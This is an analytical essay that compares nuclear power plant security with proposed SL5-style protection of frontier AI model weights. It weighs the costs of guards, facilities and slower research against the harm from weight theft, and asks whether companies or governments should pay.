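Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartmentalization rather than physical barriers. At their lower security levels, a company shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At the highest level, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and staff face travel restrictions and may have to live on site. Compartments protect secrets by stopping researchers from combining ideas across subjects, which is often how they make progress. A company could easily lose more from these rules than from an occasional leak.

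The nuclear system has the same limitation. Its fences and material accounting protect material, while separate secrecy rules cover classified knowledge. The NRC's regulations for safeguarding classified information depend on the government's clearance system, which an AI company can only partly imitate.

Stolen weights are immediately useful to anyone with enough chips to run them. A stolen method can improve every later model, but only if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. Some methods lose their value within weeks because other researchers discover them independently, so a company should save its strictest rules for the few methods likely to stay secret and useful for years.

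### How bad would a loss be?

Physics limits the harm from a reactor. The core contains a limited amount of radioactive material, which spreads with wind and water and decays over time. Most of the severe effects occur fairly close to the plant, although fallout from Chernobyl reached much of Europe in 1986. Engineers can estimate the dose at a given distance, so regulators can draw an emergency zone on a map.

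The harm from stolen weights cannot be mapped, because it depends on what the model can do and who has it. A criminal group might use a model for fraud or hacking, while a rival state might use it to speed up its own research. The thief can also give copies to others, who could cause further harm.

Stolen nuclear material is a closer comparison to stolen model weights than a reactor accident is, because in both thefts the danger depends on the thief's skill. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as the approximate amount from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive, which gives inspectors a fixed quantity to look for. AI has no equivalent, because the danger is not proportional to how much of the weights file is stolen, and even a complete file may be harmless if the model is weak.

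Plutonium-239 takes about 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity, but a model's lead over its rivals can disappear quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite evidence that from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival could match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the original computing, so stealing it would save the rival much less than when the model was new.

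This is a good argument against guarding old weights forever, but it has two limits. If a model can help someone carry out a serious attack, the danger falls only when defenses improve or the model no longer adds much to what attackers can already do, not simply when rivals build similar models. And even a short lead could be very valuable if the model can do AI research, which is the main case Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for.

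### What does nuclear security cost?

Published figures on nuclear guard forces are old and incomplete. The American Action Forum, a center-right US think tank, cited an estimate of 9,000 security staff at 61 plants, or nearly 150 per plant. If we assume, for illustration, that each person costs $150,000 a year, including training and equipment, a plant would spend about $22 million a year on security staff.

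The NRC's 2026 proposal gives a better idea of how much the industry could save from looser rules. Discounting later savings, the NRC estimates a total of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, equivalent to $45 million to $52 million a year. That is less than $1 million a year for each of the country's 55 plants, and not all of it comes from physical security.

Those savings are small compared with the cost of nuclear power. US reactors generated 816 terawatt-hours in 2024, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*, so the proposal would save about 6 cents per megawatt-hour. NEI's *Nuclear Costs in Context* (2025) puts the total generating cost at $31.76 per megawatt-hour in 2023, so the proposal would cut costs by about 0.2 percent.

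In exchange, plants could give up some important protections. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* objects that guards would no longer have to prevent some attacks that could release more radiation than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. That accident released little radiation outside the plant, so the comparison sounds worse than it is. But the group is right to ask whether such a small saving justifies relying on local police.

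Guards would be cheap for an AI company. Stargate UAE, the planned data center that Iran threatened, is priced at $30 billion. A $22 million annual guard budget would be less than 0.1 percent of that. Even the 30-year savings that the NRC estimates for the whole country would be only 2 to 3.4 percent of this one site's price.

Special buildings and equipment would cost much more. Nevo's essay for IFP, a US think tank, says that building full-scale SL5 facilities would take "tens of billions" of dollars, but it doesn't separate the extra cost of SL5 security from what the data centers would cost anyway. Planning early should reduce the extra cost. IAPS argued this for data centers, and *Driving Economics and Reducing Risks*, a report in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's research catalog, argues it for nuclear plants.

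### The price of slower research

Lost research time could cost more than the guards and perhaps more than the building work, though nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much SL5 would slow a frontier company. If a $30 billion site lasts five years, each year of use costs about $6 billion. Rules that made the site 5 percent less productive would waste $300 million a year, more than ten times the cost of the guards. The 5 percent is only an example, but it shows why a company should measure delays from escorts, approvals and data limits before it worries about the security payroll.

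Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists, who generally agreed that security was needed and that strong security was expensive, but disagreed about whether the benefits justified the cost in a particular company. Some specialists from traditional cybersecurity also doubted that shielding and soundproofing were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence work considered such measures essential against states, perhaps because each group was judging by the attackers it knew best.

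### Who should pay?

Nevo makes the clearest case for spending on security. In the IFP essay he argues, as IAPS does, that a company suffers only part of the harm from a breach. He adds that a company may fall behind its competitors if it spends heavily on security and they don't. He wants the country to develop the necessary tools now and decide later whether to use them all. This would delay most of the lost research time until a model was important enough to justify it.

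Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, also support public investment in measures that a single company can't justify commercially. More than 20 leaders and experts helped rank the paper's priorities. Joint public and private investment came sixth for importance, but the measures ranked most cost-effective were cheaper, led by a shared collection of security tools and guidance. Nevo is a senior author of this paper too, so it is not independent support for his view. The paper discloses that some of its other authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI companies and could profit from the recommendations.

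One argument against nuclear-style protection is that strict rules could help competitors abroad, as Mitch and colleagues warn. If security delays a company by a year, a rival may catch up without stealing anything. The NRC, which has decades of experience with this kind of regulation, now says in a proposal that some of its own security rules impose an unnecessary burden. But the proposal mainly concerns sabotage at reactors, so it is weak evidence that protecting AI weights against theft would be a waste.

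The objection about speed is much stronger than the one about guards. It is strongest for models that rivals will soon match anyway, and weakest for a model that could help a hostile state pull ahead in AI research. Companies can reasonably pay for protection against their own commercial losses, but the public has a reason to pay for more when a theft would endanger the country. Under Nevo's proposal, the government would own the full-scale secure sites and run them in partnership with companies. That would avoid giving the buildings to a few rich companies, but would give the government much more power over the models inside.
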